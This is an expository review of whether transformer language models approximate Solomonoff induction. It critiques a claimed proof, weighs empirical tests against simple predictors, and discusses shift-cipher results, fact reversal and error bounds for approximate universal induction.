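Young and Witbrock (2024) propose in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than other prediction methods do. They point out that transformers can in principle emulate any program, and they cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, the hypothesis that a randomly initialised network already contains small subnetworks that could do the task well if trained alone. Training would then resemble a Bayesian mixture that shifts weight to the programs that fit the data.

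The claim that language models approximate universal induction is an analogy, and Young and Witbrock report evidence against it. Transformers generalise well on tasks that need only a fixed number of memory states, but worse on tasks that need more memory. Young and Witbrock therefore suggest that a transformer may be closer to a mixture over simpler machines than to a mixture over all programs.

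Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove the connection. Their argument has five steps.

1. Use the trained model to compress a text x. The better the model predicts x, the shorter the code.
2. Build a program from the model's weights, the compressed text, the number of decoding steps and a random seed. It restores x and then samples a continuation.
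3. Treat the weights as part of the universal computer, so that they add nothing to the program's length.
4. Add up 2^(−length) over all seeds and call the total M̄(x). It cannot exceed M(x), which counts these programs and many others. Training lowers the loss, which shortens the code and raises M̄(x) towards M(x).
5. Divide M̄ for t + 1 tokens by M̄ for the first t. The result is approximately t² / (4(t + 1)²) times the model's probability for the next token. The factor is the same for every token, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

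Wan and Mei conclude that the model's predictions approximate those of Solomonoff induction, but step 5 works for any model. If a model gave every token the same probability, M̄ would too. The step shows that M̄ predicts like the model, but their conclusion requires the model to predict like M.

Step 4 does not close this gap. Zenil and colleagues object that a lower bound can rise without coming close to M, because M also includes all the other programs. They note that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument assumes that M̄ is close to M. The factor in step 5 makes that assumption hard to accept for long texts, since each token makes M̄ about four times smaller relative to the model's own probability for the text. After 100 tokens, M̄ is at least 10⁶⁰ times smaller. M can fall below the model's probability only by a constant factor, because the model is itself a computable source. M̄ shrinks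 because its code uses about two extra bits per token, and a more efficient code would avoid most of this loss.

Step 3 raises a more general problem. Which programs are short depends on the choice of universal computer, and the computer in step 3 already contains the trained model. Sterkenburg observes that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal computer and finite limits. So saying that a language model approximates Solomonoff induction is uninformative unless one chooses the computer independently of the model.

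Wan and Mei also use the theory to recommend filling a prompt with examples on which the model is unsure of the right answer. Models classified text better with these examples than with ones on which they were confident, and this was particularly true of smaller models. The result gives the theory little support, since many accounts of learning predict that surprising examples teach more.

### Arguments and tests against

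Zenil and colleagues argue that training on log loss does not by itself produce Solomonoff induction, because the loss has no term for program length. A transformer might still learn to weigh programs by length, but something other than the loss would have to cause it. This is hard to dispute, because log loss weights each source by its share of the corpus.

They also measured how well 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predicted sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a simple counting method that predicts each symbol from how often it has occurred and ignores patterns. A mixture that includes this method at a weight of 0.10 can never fall more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind it. On the worst sequence of 24 symbols, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

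The 3.32-bit limit depends on the 0.10 weight that the researchers gave the counting method. Solomonoff induction also includes this method but weights it by the length of its program, so if that program were 13 bits long, Solomonoff induction could fall up to 13 bits behind the counting method. Over 256 symbols, the three models closest to the limit settled between 7 and 13 bits behind, as a mixture with a smaller weight on counting would. Three other models kept falling further behind, which is stronger evidence against the claim that they approximate universal induction.

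Two features of the test weaken even that evidence. The test discarded any probability the models put on tokens other than the three digits, which was sometimes most of it and reached 83% in one case. In 80 of 91 comparisons, the researchers also rejected the hypothesis that a model was any mixture of the 177,591 programs. A true Solomonoff predictor would fail this test too, because it considers programs outside that set.

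An informal one-week experiment by a theoretical computer scientist gave a more favourable result. It used 10,000 outputs of random programs, written as 0s and 1s. GPT-2 models trained only on text predicted these outputs nearly as well as a transformer trained for the task, and much better than statistical models that use only the last few symbols. Larger GPT-2 models did not consistently do better, though they seemed to have a slight advantage on long sequences.

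The comparison somewhat favours GPT-2, because the specialised transformer had about a tenth of the training used in the work it copied. Most of the outputs were also short, so the average total loss mainly reflects the first few predictions. Zenil and colleagues also found no steady gain from size when they measured how closely models' losses followed program length. Larger models came closer to the length-weighted mixture in one family but moved away from it in another. Adding a space after each digit changed both trends, so they concluded that they had not established any effect of size.

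### Training on random programs

Developers can bring a model closer to Solomonoff induction by changing its training data. *Learning Universal Predictors* trains networks on the outputs of random programs, with limits on program length, running time and output length. If the network can represent the ideal predictor and training finds it, the network's predictions approach the rescaled version of M as the limits and the amount of data grow. The paper calls these assumptions unrealistic. It also proves that sampling interesting programs more often, by a factor of 137 in its experiments, can still give a universal mixture.

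Larger networks did better, and large transformers transferred what they had learned to other tasks. On another kind of data, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, the largest transformers and LSTMs matched the optimal Bayesian predictor. But Young and Witbrock point out that the transformers were often the worst networks on sequences longer than those in training, and they suspect the positional encoding is the cause. These results show that the usual training objective can push a network towards universal induction when the data come from random programs, but language models train mostly on data produced by people.

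### A prior over human writing

On a rival view, pretraining gives a model a prior over human writing, in which a source is probable because people often write that way, even if its program is long. The two priors make different predictions about shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Programs for shifts of 12 and 13 are almost the same length, but a shift of 13 is much more common online.

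*Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 paper by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 did much better with the common shift. GPT-4 also decoded a cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. In 2024 the same researchers tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which was much more accurate overall but still did better on probable answers and common tasks, and used fewer reasoning tokens on them.

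A Bayesian who applied the shift without error would show no such effect, because only one sentence fits the coded text. The prior matters when decoding is unreliable. Suppose a familiar sentence differs from the right answer by one letter and is 1,000 times more probable beforehand. If the predictor assigns a 1% probability to having misread that letter, the odds favour the wrong sentence by about 10 to 1. The effect is therefore consistent with a model that decodes badly, which is still a failure, but makes reasonable use of a prior based on human writing.

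The two views could be compatible if a language model resembles a universal mixture conditioned on a great deal of human writing. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends this conditioned mixture as a standard, arguing that if every way of designing a predictor is computable, no method available to us is likely to predict much better than a universal mixture with the same background information.

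Sterkenburg doubts that such a standard offers much guidance. Any computable approximation loses the property that made the ideal attractive, which is success on every computable source. The advice to approximate it then amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible. He recommends studying the particular assumptions that a learning method makes and the data they suit. Giving shorter programs more weight, for example, helps only if the data tend to come from short programs. In one test by Zenil and colleagues with a fixed class of programs, this weighting predicted 65.4% of later bits correctly, while weighting all the programs equally predicted 74.8%.

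### Reversal and learning from a corpus

Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence and has no training stage, so it must be extended before we can compare it with training. One could join all the documents into one sequence, but their order could then add information that the documents don't contain. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) instead gives a weight to every universal computer, updates the weights after each document according to the probability each computer assigned to it, and uses the reweighted computers to predict the next document. Young proves that this is still a form of Solomonoff induction, and that its average excess error per document falls to zero as the dataset grows.

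Such a predictor would learn to reverse facts, because storing a fact once takes less space than storing it twice. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a transformer on 19,800 facts about 1,000 entities in both directions and on 200 more in only one. Naming one entity out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a program that stored both directions separately would use nearly 200,000 more bits for facts than one that stored each fact once and had a rule for reversing it. Even if the rule took several thousand bits, the universal prior would overwhelmingly favour the shorter program, which also reverses the remaining 200 facts. The transformer reversed almost none of them.

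The failure to reverse facts learned in training counts against the claim that training updates on the corpus as a Bayesian would, and against Wan and Mei's description of training as a search for the shortest program. It does not count against Bayesian learning in context, where models reverse facts easily. It also does not show that training can never find the shorter program, since Wang and Sun's transformers learned to reverse facts when each entity was a single symbol.

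A defender of the claim could reply that an approximation may contain errors. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how large these errors can be. If a model's total log loss on sequences from the mixture is at most η bits above the ideal, its extra squared error, averaged over all sources, is at most proportional to η. For a single source with prior weight w, the extra squared error can be as large as about η/w.

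The proof uses an opening that is rare in the mixture but certain under one particular source. Replacing the next N predictions after it with 50–50 guesses adds at most one bit of loss per guess, and only when the opening occurs. If the opening's probability is one in a million, 10,000 such guesses raise the expected loss by at most 0.01 bits. Yet the rare source is deterministic, so under it the model guesses 50–50 on 10,000 symbols that the source fully determines. Questions about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son are rare openings of this kind, so a model can fail them and still have an excellent average loss. The reply therefore defends only a weak version of the claim, in which a model close to the ideal on average may be far from it on any particular rare prompt.

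### Order effects and probability errors

Order effects in the prompt are weaker evidence against the claim, because Solomonoff induction's prior includes sources in which order matters, so its predictions could also depend on the order of a short list of coin tosses.

The error bound limits how long this can last. The predictor with fading counts multiplies its old counts by 0.88 at each toss. On a fair coin, its squared error settles at about 0.032 per toss, so the total grows without limit. If the coin's program took 100 bits, Solomonoff induction could accumulate a total squared error of at most 69, which the fading predictor would pass after about 2,200 tosses. Order effects that stayed the same size on lists of many thousands of tosses would therefore also be evidence that a model does not approximate universal induction. Chlon and colleagues measured excess loss after 256 tosses, which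 is too few to show whether the order effects persist.

The probability errors that models share with people fit the view that models learn a prior over human writing. But a universal mixture that had read the same corpus would predict these errors too, so they don't help us choose between the two views. They are evidence against treating a model's stated probabilities as the result of universal induction about the world. The errors that go in opposite directions in different recent models fit neither view.
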